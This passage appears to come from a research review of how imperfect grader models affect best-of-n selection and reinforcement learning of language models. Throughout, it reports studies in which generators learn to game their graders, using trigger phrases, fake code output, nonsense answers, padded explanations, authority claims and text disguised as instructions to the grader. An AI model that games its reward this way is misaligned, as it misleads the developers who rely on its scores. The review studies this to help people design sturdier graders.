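Selection can also fail when the grader has scored the proofs correctly. MaxProof, the system that Chen and colleagues built at MiniMax, starts with 32 proofs of a problem and grades each one four times, keeping the lowest grade. It then revises promising proofs for up to ten rounds, adding up to eight new proofs per round. On problem 2 of the 2026 USAMO, the best proof scored 2 out of 7 until a rewrite in the eighth round scored 6, but the system still submitted a proof worth 2.

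MaxProof makes its final choice by having the model compare the four highest-scoring proofs in pairs, with three votes per comparison. Here the model preferred a 2-point proof, which Chen and colleagues attribute to style. The choice came from these comparisons, so this was not a case of optimising too hard against the grader score. Submitting the proof with the highest grader score, a 6, would have earned four more points if that score was accurate. The 6 seems to come from the automated grader, because the experts reviewed only the submitted proofs.

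The system uses comparisons because several proofs often have similar scores, and some of those scores may be false positives. On the other 11 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2026 USAMO, it submitted a proof with the highest score in the pool. Using comparisons only to break ties would have prevented this failure, but the comparisons could then not have overruled a false positive that alone had the highest score.

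### When much larger samples reverse the gains

None of these experiments on full proofs traced a complete rise and fall. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) did so in a toy setting outside mathematics. The task is to find a short program, made of operations such as "add 1" and "square", that gives the right output for eight inputs. A program's true quality is the share of outputs it gets right. The grader is a linear model that estimates this quality without running the program, based on the program's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations appears.

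Across 60 tasks, a program picked at random got 8% of outputs right on average. Running 2,048 programs and picking the best raised this to 83%. When the grader picked instead, the share of correct outputs peaked near n = 512 and fell to 10% at n = 2,048, while the grader score continued to rise. An experiment that stopped at n = 16 would have missed the fall.

The collapse did not recur when Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the experiment with about 10 billion possible programs and predictions fixed in advance. With the simple grader, true quality levelled off, at 0.19 for n = 256 and 0.18 for n = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. With a stronger grader, it was still rising at n = 4,096. The earlier steep fall at n = 2,048 therefore shows what can happen with a crude grader, but it is weak evidence of the n at which quality would start to fall with a modern proof grader.

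Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as graders of real code, again without letting them run it. They measured the true quality of the grader's picks as a share of what a perfect selector would achieve. On a set of basic Python problems, this share fell from 84% at n = 2 to 73% at n = 32 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 86% to 82%, which was not statistically significant. A falling share means that the grader's picks fall further short of a perfect selector's, though the quality of the chosen programs may still be rising.

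Models can fool these graders without being trained to do so. For 13% of the problems where attempts differed in quality, at least one of 32 ordinary attempts scored 0.8 or more with the grader but passed at most a fifth of the tests. When the researchers told a model to write subtly wrong code on purpose, most of its code was correct.

### What 16 attempts can miss

Small samples are unlikely to contain rare mistakes. If a generator hits a blind spot with probability b on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n attempts is

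$$1-(1-b)^n$$

| Share of attempts that hit the blind spot | Chance of a hit in 16 attempts | In 256 attempts | In 2,048 attempts | Expected hits in 76,800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% | 768 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 87% | 77 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 19% | 8 |

An experiment with 29 problems and 16 attempts at each is more likely to reveal a blind spot than an experiment with a single problem. But a 1% blind spot would still appear on only about four problems, where it would be easy to mistake for ordinary grading error, and a 0.1% blind spot would probably not appear at all.

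Training uses far more attempts than best-of-n selection. The QED-Nano run described earlier graded 1,024 proofs per batch, so 75 batches of that size would contain 76,800 proofs. If the generator never changed, about 77 would hit a 0.1% blind spot. Because training reinforces such proofs, the real number could be much higher. A grader can therefore show almost no loss in a best-of-16 test and still have a blind spot that the generator will hit during training.

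This makes a good best-of-16 result weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against. A bad result is more informative, because it shows that mistakes are common enough to matter after very little search. It is easier to enlarge the pool of proofs than to get more expert marking. Researchers could generate thousands of proofs, let the grader score them all, and ask experts to read only the top few for each problem. This would show whether the proofs the grader scores highest are correct, though not the highest mark experts would give any proof in the pool.

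### Using the same faulty grader for selection and for training

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found that random grader errors hurt selection more than training. The experiment used final answers to GSM8K problems and a small, 1-billion-parameter generator. Hou started with a program that checks answers against the key, then damaged it in two ways. One version reversed a fixed share of its verdicts at random. The other checked only whether the response had the required format.

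For selection, the untrained generator wrote 32 responses to each of 512 questions. For training, the same graders supplied the rewards for 80 steps of GRPO, with 256 responses per step. Hou then measured accuracy with the undamaged checker and calculated how much of the gain from a perfect grader remained with the damaged ones.

| Grader | Gain kept in best-of-32 selection | Gain kept in training (two runs) |
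|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| Format check only | about 0% | 30% and 16% |

Selection with a perfect grader raised accuracy from 21% to 77%. With 10% of the grader's verdicts reversed, selection reached 53%, and with 30% reversed, only 29%. Training with the perfect grader raised accuracy from 18% to 44%, and the two training runs with 10% of verdicts reversed reached 42% and 46%. Hou warns against comparing the absolute figures for selection and training because they come from different sets of questions.

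Grader errors make selection less accurate because it picks only one response. If only one of 32 responses is right, a grader that reverses 10% of its verdicts will also accept about three wrong ones. The errors therefore reduce accuracy most on hard questions, where few responses are right, as the earlier calculation of a grader's precision predicts.

Training learns from thousands of responses rather than picking one, so random grading errors largely cancel out. A right answer still earns a higher reward than a wrong one on average, 0.9 compared with 0.1. The errors shrink this gap, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't exactly undo the shrinkage, as Hou argues it does, because the errors also add variation. When a fifth of responses are right, the gap shrinks from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.8. However, the optimiser also rescales its updates, which helps make up for the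 weaker signal.

Part of the gain in training may have had little to do with the grader. Before training, the generator was right 42% of the time when it always chose the most probable next token, but only 21% of the time when it sampled tokens at random. The main results use random sampling, so any training that made the responses less random could have raised accuracy. This may be why rewarding format alone helped. The result for random errors does not depend on this effect. When Hou measured accuracy without random sampling, on separate validation questions, a run with 10% of verdicts reversed still kept 99% of the gain after 60 steps.

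The study is small, with only one training run using the perfect grader and only 80 training steps. More importantly, neither imperfect grader made a rare error that the generator could learn to trigger often. Whether Hou's grader reversed a verdict depended on an effectively random function of the response's exact text, so the generator could not learn a style of answer that reliably triggered an error. The format check could be exploited, and 97% of responses passed it by the end of training, but it was so crude that most passed from the start.

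## Training experiments in which a hidden answer key keeps score

To track correctness throughout a training run, researchers need a gold standard that takes almost no effort to apply, so most use problems with final answers. The grader alone supplies the reward, and researchers measure how many answers are right using an answer key that the generator never sees.

In some of these experiments, the grader receives only the problem and the attempt, like a proof grader with no reference solution. In others, it also receives the correct final answer and only checks whether the attempt's answer matches. None involves full proofs, and nearly all the generators are small, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

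### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on the GSM8K word problems. The same model acted as generator and grader. Each of the two rounds had four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. It graded each answer without seeing the key.
3. The training program paired answers the grader had accepted with answers to the same question that it had rejected.
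4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs, made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

After training, the grader accepted 93.8% of the model's answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 71.6%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The answers had changed, not just the grader. When Zhou kept the original model as the grader, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after. The newly accepted answers were neatly laid out and somewhat shorter than before, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

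As a control, Zhou ran the same training but used the answer key to choose the pairs. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Training on the grader's verdicts, by contrast, raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the grader's verdicts rather than from DPO.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning and asking for a short structured answer, which left many wrong answers for training to work on. The effect also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 12B as generator and grader, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

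### Why generators that are usually wrong are most exposed

The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the grader's two error rates. Let c be the generator's accuracy, f the grader's false-positive rate and g its false-negative rate, meaning the share of correct answers it rejects. The pass rate is c(1 − g) + (1 − c)f, the same sum as the chance of acceptance in the resampling formula. Subtracting c gives

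$$\text{gap} = (1-c)f - cg$$

Before training, Zhou's model had c = 0.209, f = 0.651 and g = 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training raised the gap to 0.735. About two thirds of the final gap existed before training because the grader already accepted most wrong answers.

No grader can accept more than 100% of answers, so f cannot exceed 1 and the gap cannot exceed 1 − c. This limit follows from arithmetic, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable bound. The informative result is how close training came to the limit, which was about 0.80 in this case.

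When a generator is usually right, the gap between its pass rate and its true accuracy stays small because the grader has few wrong answers to accept. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B solved 84% of a set of GSM8K-style problems, and its gap after training was only 0.09, even though the grader accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A grader with the same error rates would produce a much larger gap on problems the generator usually gets wrong. If a model can prove only 5% of the problems in a set, and its grader accepts every correct proof and half of the wrong ones, the pass rate will be 52.5%, a gap of 0.475.

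The relevant difficulty is how hard the problems are for the particular generator. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B with reasoning was right 64% of the time, and the gap before any training was again only 0.09.

### Do stronger graders help?

Zhou also gave the trained model's wrong answers to larger graders. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of them, compared with 57% of the wrong answers from before training. But the original 4B model rejected nearly all of the trained model's wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. Using a grader larger than the generator was not enough to catch the errors here, but nobody had trained the generator against the 14B model.

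Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained against graders of different strengths to find out whether the damage depends on the grader's quality or on its lead over the generator. The distinction matters in practice because the lead shrinks as the generator improves, even if the grader does not change.

Wang used GRPO on GSM8K with two generators, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight graders, in 12 pairings. The graders saw no reference answer. They had to judge each solution with a single yes or no, without reasoning first, and the reward came from the relative probability of the two words. These are the results for the smaller generator, which began with 33% accuracy on 200 test problems:

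| Grader | Ranking accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Test accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
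| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

A grader's ranking accuracy, often called its AUC, is the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Across all 12 pairings, graders with a higher AUC tended to end up less fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69). The larger grader also did better within each family. But size was a poor guide across families, since the three graders with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false-positive rates of 47%, 76% and 89%.

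Even the best grader only prevented a decline, and no pairing improved test accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Accuracy on the training attempts rose in most pairings, but where Wang checked, this was mainly because the generator's sampling had become less random. The same effect complicates Hou's results.

Wang then used the answer key as the reward. This raised the larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the graders had caused its lack of progress. The smaller generator gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. This short training run may not have been able to improve the smaller generator much with any reward, so its flat accuracy with the Qwen 7B grader is weak evidence against that grader.

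The wrong solutions that the graders accepted were fluent and complete. In a problem about how many pictures three people drew altogether, the 1.5B generator correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then gave the sum as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen 7B grader scored this solution 0.82 out of 1. In a sample of 220 accepted solutions that were wrong according to the answer key, the first error was in the plan in 127 and in a calculation in 54.

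To separate the two explanations, Wang compared pairings chosen in advance. The Qwen 3B grader is 6.3 times the size of its 0.5B generator, while the Qwen 7B grader is 4.9 times the size of its 1.5B generator. The 3B grader's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting level to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B grader. If the grader's size lead over the generator were decisive, the 3B grader should have taken at least as long. In another planned comparison, a 1.5B grader with the larger lead also reached the halfway point sooner, in 19 steps, compared with 37 for a 3B grader with the smaller lead.

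This is limited evidence against the idea that the lead determines the pace. Wang's measure of the lead is partly based on the grader's AUC, and 12 pairings with two to four runs each are too few to separate the effects of the lead and the AUC statistically. Also, no grader was clearly weaker than its generator. The only grader smaller than its generator, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the test problems, while its generator solved 61%.

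### When the generator overtakes the grader

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied a generator that becomes better than its grader. The generator was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the grader was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both are much larger than the other models described here. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers. The grader saw no answer key, and the reward was the average of eight verdicts on whether the final answer was right.

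The grader could solve 67% of the validation problems itself, and the generator started slightly below that. In ordinary training against this grader, the generator's accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell while the grader score kept rising. With the answer key as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77%. Training against the grader therefore achieved most of the improvement possible with the answer key, even though the generator became better at the problems than the grader. Continued training then lost part of that improvement.

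This is over-optimisation in the full sense because accuracy rose and then fell, whereas in Zhou's and Wang's experiments it hardly improved. Kenton and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a developer can't see the peak and doesn't know when to stop.

The decline came sooner with an even weaker grader. This fits both explanations Wang compared, because a weaker grader is lower in quality and also further behind the generator.

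Outside mathematics, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders on medical and science tasks. The weaker grader agreed with a panel of reference graders on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger on 92%. A generator trained against the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while one trained against the stronger grader was still improving when training ended. But the panel continued to reject some of the newly credited points throughout the second run. A better grader seems to allow more useful training, but these experiments give no evidence that it removes the problem.

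### Why accuracy measured before training misleads

Developers can test a grader in advance on answers with known labels. In Wang's experiment, this test would have been a fairly good guide to choosing one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a case where it favoured the wrong grader.

Their graders had the correct final answer. A rule-based program first compared it with the generator's answer, and a language model checked again whenever the program found no match. This helps because such programs often reject right answers written in an unexpected form. With a 1.5B model as the second checker, a 7B generator averaged 57.3% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 55.0% with the program alone.

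Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.5B model to grade better. On the difficult cases that the program had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. But when the improved grader was used in training, the generator learned to fool it by submitting a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text as its answer. After about 450 steps, the grader's scores rose sharply, while those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as the gold standard, later fell steeply. The original grader was less accurate, but its scores stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

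*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse on GSM8K, in which a 1.5B grader that had been given the correct answers still accepted nonsense from a 0.5B generator.

These results probably differ from Wang's because the graders made a different kind of mistake. Wang's generators exploited fluent wrong solutions, which are common in any sample of their work, so testing a grader on such a sample measures how often it accepts them. Answers made of stray symbols are so rare in ordinary samples that accepting them barely affects the test result.

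Testing graders directly on nonsense answers is not enough to predict which ones will cause problems in training either. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of nonsense answer on their graders. The original 1.5B model accepted 24% of the answers that consisted only of symbols and the fine-tuned version accepted 30%, yet only the fine-tuned version had problems during training. The researchers suspected that their generators were too weak to find the original model's flaws.

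### Predicting which blind spot a generator finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more exact explanation. Training can reinforce a faulty pattern only if the generator produces it and the grader accepts it. If the generator produces the pattern with probability p, the grader accepts it with probability f, and each training step contains N responses, the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start is

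$$x = N p f$$

They call this the pattern's exposure. Because N was 256 in all their runs, ranking patterns by x gives the same order as ranking them by p × f.

The tests used 14 kinds of faulty response, including bare punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, opening phrases with no work after them, and text disguised as an instruction to the grader. The generator had 1.5 billion parameters, the problems had whole-number answers, and all seven graders received the correct answer.

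The generator hardly ever produced these patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues trained it to. They took 2,000 of its correct solutions, replaced some with faulty responses containing the patterns, and fine-tuned it on the result. They made three starting models this way. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one model, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, in an order that varied between patterns. This let them change how often the generator produced a pattern without changing how readily a grader accepted it.

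They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, three of them without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted responses of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next check. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in 6, and the one the generator produced most often came first in 2.

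A smaller set of runs, with only two planted patterns each, shows why both factors matter. In one run, the grader accepted an empty explanation 90% of the time and a bare claim of authority 61% of the time. The generator produced the claim of authority more often, in 2.1% of responses compared with 0.6% for the empty explanation. This gave the claim of authority the higher exposure, at about 3.3 rewarded responses per step compared with 1.4, and it took over first. An audit of the grader alone would have singled out the empty explanation instead. In all six runs of this kind, the pattern with the higher exposure took over first.

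Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it was exploited, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. This helps explain the puzzle in Huang and colleagues' results. Lyu and colleagues trained against the same two graders on hard problems, and the fine-tuned grader was exploited in all three runs. The original grader, which was less accurate, was exploited in only one run, the only one in which a pattern's exposure passed 1.92.

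However, the score describes only the start of training. In six runs, a second pattern took hold later, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, another can spread only if the grader accepts it even more reliably.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. Exploitation still occurred in all four, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three. In the two runs where the blocked pattern had originally been exploited first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Blocking one pattern therefore delays exploitation only slightly if another has nearly as much exposure.

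### Why hard problems make exploitation easier

Exploitation in the main runs occurred only on hard problems, which the generator had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of the twelve pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, a pattern of exploitation became established on the hard problems alone. The reverse never happened.

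GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, which helps explain this. In a group of eight, a single accepted attempt has an advantage of about 2.6, while each of seven accepted attempts has about 0.4. (The version of the standard deviation that Lyu and colleagues use gives 2.5 and 0.35.) On a hard problem, a faulty attempt that the grader accepts is often the only accepted attempt in its group.

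A faulty pattern on an easy problem also has to compete with honest attempts that the grader usually accepts. If a is the share of all responses that the grader accepts, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

$$\frac{f-a}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

A pattern that the grader accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of +1.0 on hard problems, where the grader accepts about 20% of responses, and −0.1 on easy problems, where it accepts about 65%. Training on easy problems therefore makes the pattern slightly less common, even though most examples of it earn a reward. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread. Multiplying a pattern's average advantage by its frequency gave a score that separated exploited from unexploited patterns a little better than exposure did.

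The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the calculation applies to any grader, and a model training on proofs it can rarely complete is in the same position as this generator on its hard problems.

### How much depends on the planted patterns

The three control runs without planted patterns, which used hard problems and the most easily fooled grader, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the generator's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds. Even if a grader accepted all 19, the exposure would be less than 0.03, or about eight rewarded responses in a whole run. In the main runs, each pattern that the generator came to exploit had been rewarded at least 234 times before exploitation began.

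The experiment therefore shows what happens to faulty patterns already present at a low rate, but provides little evidence about how a generator might discover one that it almost never produces. Huang and colleagues planted no faulty patterns, and their generator still discovered some. Their generator was larger, and the trouble began after step 300.

Fluent mistakes occur in training without being planted. Wang's 0.5B generator initially got about 22% of its training attempts right, and the Qwen 1.5B grader accepted 45% of the wrong ones. With 64 attempts per step, the grader accepted about 22 wrong solutions per step from the beginning. These errors are too varied to count as a single pattern, but their frequency helps explain why Wang's weaker graders failed within a few dozen steps. A proof that covers its hardest step with a stock phrase looks like ordinary mathematical writing, so it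 is probably closer to these errors than to an answer made of punctuation.

### Audits that go stale during training

Testing the grader on fresh outputs throughout training seems sensible because the generator changes. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that these tests can raise a false alarm when the grader checks only one of several requirements, such as a single item in a marking scheme.

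Suppose a GSM8K response succeeds only if it has the right answer and presents it in the required format. A developer has a grader for the format and tests it by how well it ranks successes above failures. Let q be the share of failures that have the correct format. A perfect format checker ranks successes above all the badly formatted failures, but it gives the other failures the same score as the successes. Counting ties as half, its ranking accuracy is

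$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

In the experiment, training raised the success rate from 30% to 65%. The generator also learned the format, which raised q from 0.16 to 0.96. This would lower a perfect format checker's score from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance. The real format grader's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still tell badly formatted answers from successes almost perfectly. The same would happen to a grader that checks induction proofs for a base case once the generator learned always to include one.

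Real exploitation can produce the same fall in the score, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which has happened. Retraining the grader in response can do damage. On a benchmark for processing heart signals, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained small graders that could check their own requirement perfectly, using fresh outputs labelled only by overall success. Their ranking accuracy on that requirement dropped from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. Using the correct labels for the requirement prevented most of the damage, but in one of four set-ups accuracy still fell to 0.77, because the improved generator's outputs contained too few of the relevant failures to learn from. Mixing in outputs from before training kept accuracy at 1.00 in all four. These graders were not language models, but developers of proof graders could apply the same simple remedy by keeping old failures in the training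 data and testing each part of the grader on the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

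## Random grading errors compared with systematic ones

Training often succeeds with a grader that makes many mistakes. Hou's generator kept most of its gain when the grader reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, and other researchers report little loss at 20%. Yet several graders described in the previous section started with similar error rates, and generators learned to fool them. Most of this disagreement arises because the studies looked at different kinds of error.

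*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on something else in the problem or the response, such as a phrase or a format. A blind spot is a systematic false positive. Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the generator can learn to trigger or avoid them.

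### Why random errors should only slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. With f and g again standing for the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates, its net signal is J = 1 − f − g, which is the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. If it accepts a share a of all responses, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by

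$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

When J is positive, each update favours correct responses on average, and in this model accuracy eventually approaches 100%. When J is zero the generator drifts, and when J is negative it gets worse. A grader that reverses 30% of its verdicts has J = 0.4, so training with it should lead to the same result as training with a perfect grader, only more slowly. The model assumes that the generator sometimes solves the problem, because training cannot reinforce a correct response that never appears. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter generator to write Python programs, and it switched from improving to deteriorating around J = 0, as predicted.

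### Training that survived an error-prone grader

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested tolerance to grading errors on basic Python problems. Their 8-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 programs per problem, and three unit tests checked each program. They reversed every test result for all 16 programs at once with a fixed probability. The validation score, roughly the average share of tests passed, was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at error rates up to 20% and was 2 points lower at 30%. The best score in each run fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. The confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points, so the results at low error rates are less certain than they look.

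These errors were also unusually mild. Reversing the results for a whole group flips the sign of every advantage, so the update cancels some earlier progress but does not favour any particular kind of wrong program. The researchers drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so the grader did not consistently misgrade the same problems. When they instead reversed results for individual programs, at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.884 without errors.

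Experiments in final-answer mathematics give similar evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator still rose from 5% to 72% on a set of competition problems, compared with 76% with no rewards reversed. A related model improved by 21 points on the same problems with purely random rewards, possibly because it had seen them before, so Qwen results need some care. But Lv and colleagues' generator learned nothing when they reversed half the rewards, so the signal remaining in the 40% experiment seems to have mattered.

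Real graders' errors are less likely to be random. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained generators with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Language models graded each answer against a rubric, with 12 graders chosen for training from the 52 screened. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained generators, and their scores served as the gold standard.

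Training with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B as the grader gave scores an average of 1 point below those from the best grader in each comparison and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the gold-standard models. An even cheaper option saved 99.7% and fell 2.7 points short on average, but on one set of medical questions it fell 6 points short and achieved less than half of the available improvement. Most of the saving came from lower prices per token. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma.

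Agreement with the gold standard did not reliably identify the best grader. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with it more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the generator trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok 4.20. Very weak graders did cause harm, and one left the 1.7-billion-parameter generator well below its starting score.

This is good evidence that developers need not pay for the most expensive grader, but weaker evidence that grading errors are harmless. The researchers picked out the two cheap choices after seeing the results, did not repeat runs in a controlled way, and did not test whether generators exploited their graders. Since the gold standard was a set of language models, it may have shared some of the training graders' biases. The researchers also did not train a generator with the gold-standard models, so the study cannot show whether using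 those more expensive models would have produced a better generator.

### Errors that a generator can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a grader for decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their two generators, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect grader. Random errors in one direction, at rates of 20% or 50%, mostly delayed this improvement.

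Systematic false positives did more damage than random ones, and the amount depended on the behaviour they rewarded. When the grader accepted any response containing "Certainly", the larger generator began its answers with that word but otherwise did mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%. The generator wrote imitation code with an invented output when the grader accepted any response containing "python", and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

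To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage a perfect grader would give to the pre-training responses containing it. Common phrases led to collapse if this value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases died out if the value was negative, but could spread if it was positive, because training on correct answers made them more common. How common a phrase is at first therefore helps to predict whether it takes hold, while its conditional advantage helps to predict how much accuracy is lost.

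A lower grading error rate could even reduce final accuracy. One grader accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, which caused accuracy to plateau. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but final accuracy was lower, probably because the generator learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Using a perfect grader on every tenth step was enough to prevent a plateau, though progress was still delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and even then the generator usually kept producing the trigger phrase alongside its correct work.

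*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of faulty graders on a task outside mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter generator had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing which of ten features were relevant. The rules cover only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal set of reasons that the explanation cites), and penalises wrong decisions and excessive length.

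Every run started from a true reward of 0.731 and lasted 150 steps. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | Final true reward |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Has one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
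| Treats some similar features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |

The grader that checked only for sufficiency could not penalise padding, since citing every feature is always enough to settle the decision. The generator learned to cite about eight features when it needed only three. In the first run, the grader score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The recall-only grader also rewarded padding. The grader that checked only the decision failed instead because it passed nearly every response, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

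Several other faulty graders did no clear harm. The grader with a missing rule made systematic errors and gave scores far below the true reward, but it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score, so an error that lowers every score in a group by the same amount has no effect.

In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the generator always performed worse with the sufficiency grader than with the exact grader, and clearly worse in seven. But the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

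### How far the distinction explains the results

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate. The generator cannot learn random errors, so they average out over many responses. But if a grader reliably accepts a behaviour the generator can repeat, training will make that behaviour more common. This explains most of Egashira and colleagues' results and the padding, and it fits Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's data on real graders. When a 4-billion-parameter language model replaced the unit tests, the generator's validation score peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the grader score kept rising. A 30-billion-parameter grader gave a final score of 0.869.

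*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is harder to classify by type of error. Language models' grading errors are unlikely to be purely random, yet most of the graders were useful. The generators may have been unable to exploit these errors within about 100 steps, or the gold-standard models may have missed the exploitation. One comparison suggests that the kind of error mattered. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the gold standard about equally well, but Gemma produced one of the best generators, while the generator graded by Qwen3 8B, which began as a copy of its grader, ended below its starting score. The study did not establish why the results differed.

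Not every systematic false positive spreads. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming problems whose unit tests accept some wrong programs. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with these tests than with stricter ones, and close to half of the falsely rewarded programs were definitely wrong. But according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, held-out accuracy hardly changed, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The generator was rewarded for mistakes it was already making. It probably did not learn to make more of them because each weak test let through a different bug, which left no single habit to reinforce. A stock phrase that hides a missing step is more dangerous because it can earn reward on many problems.

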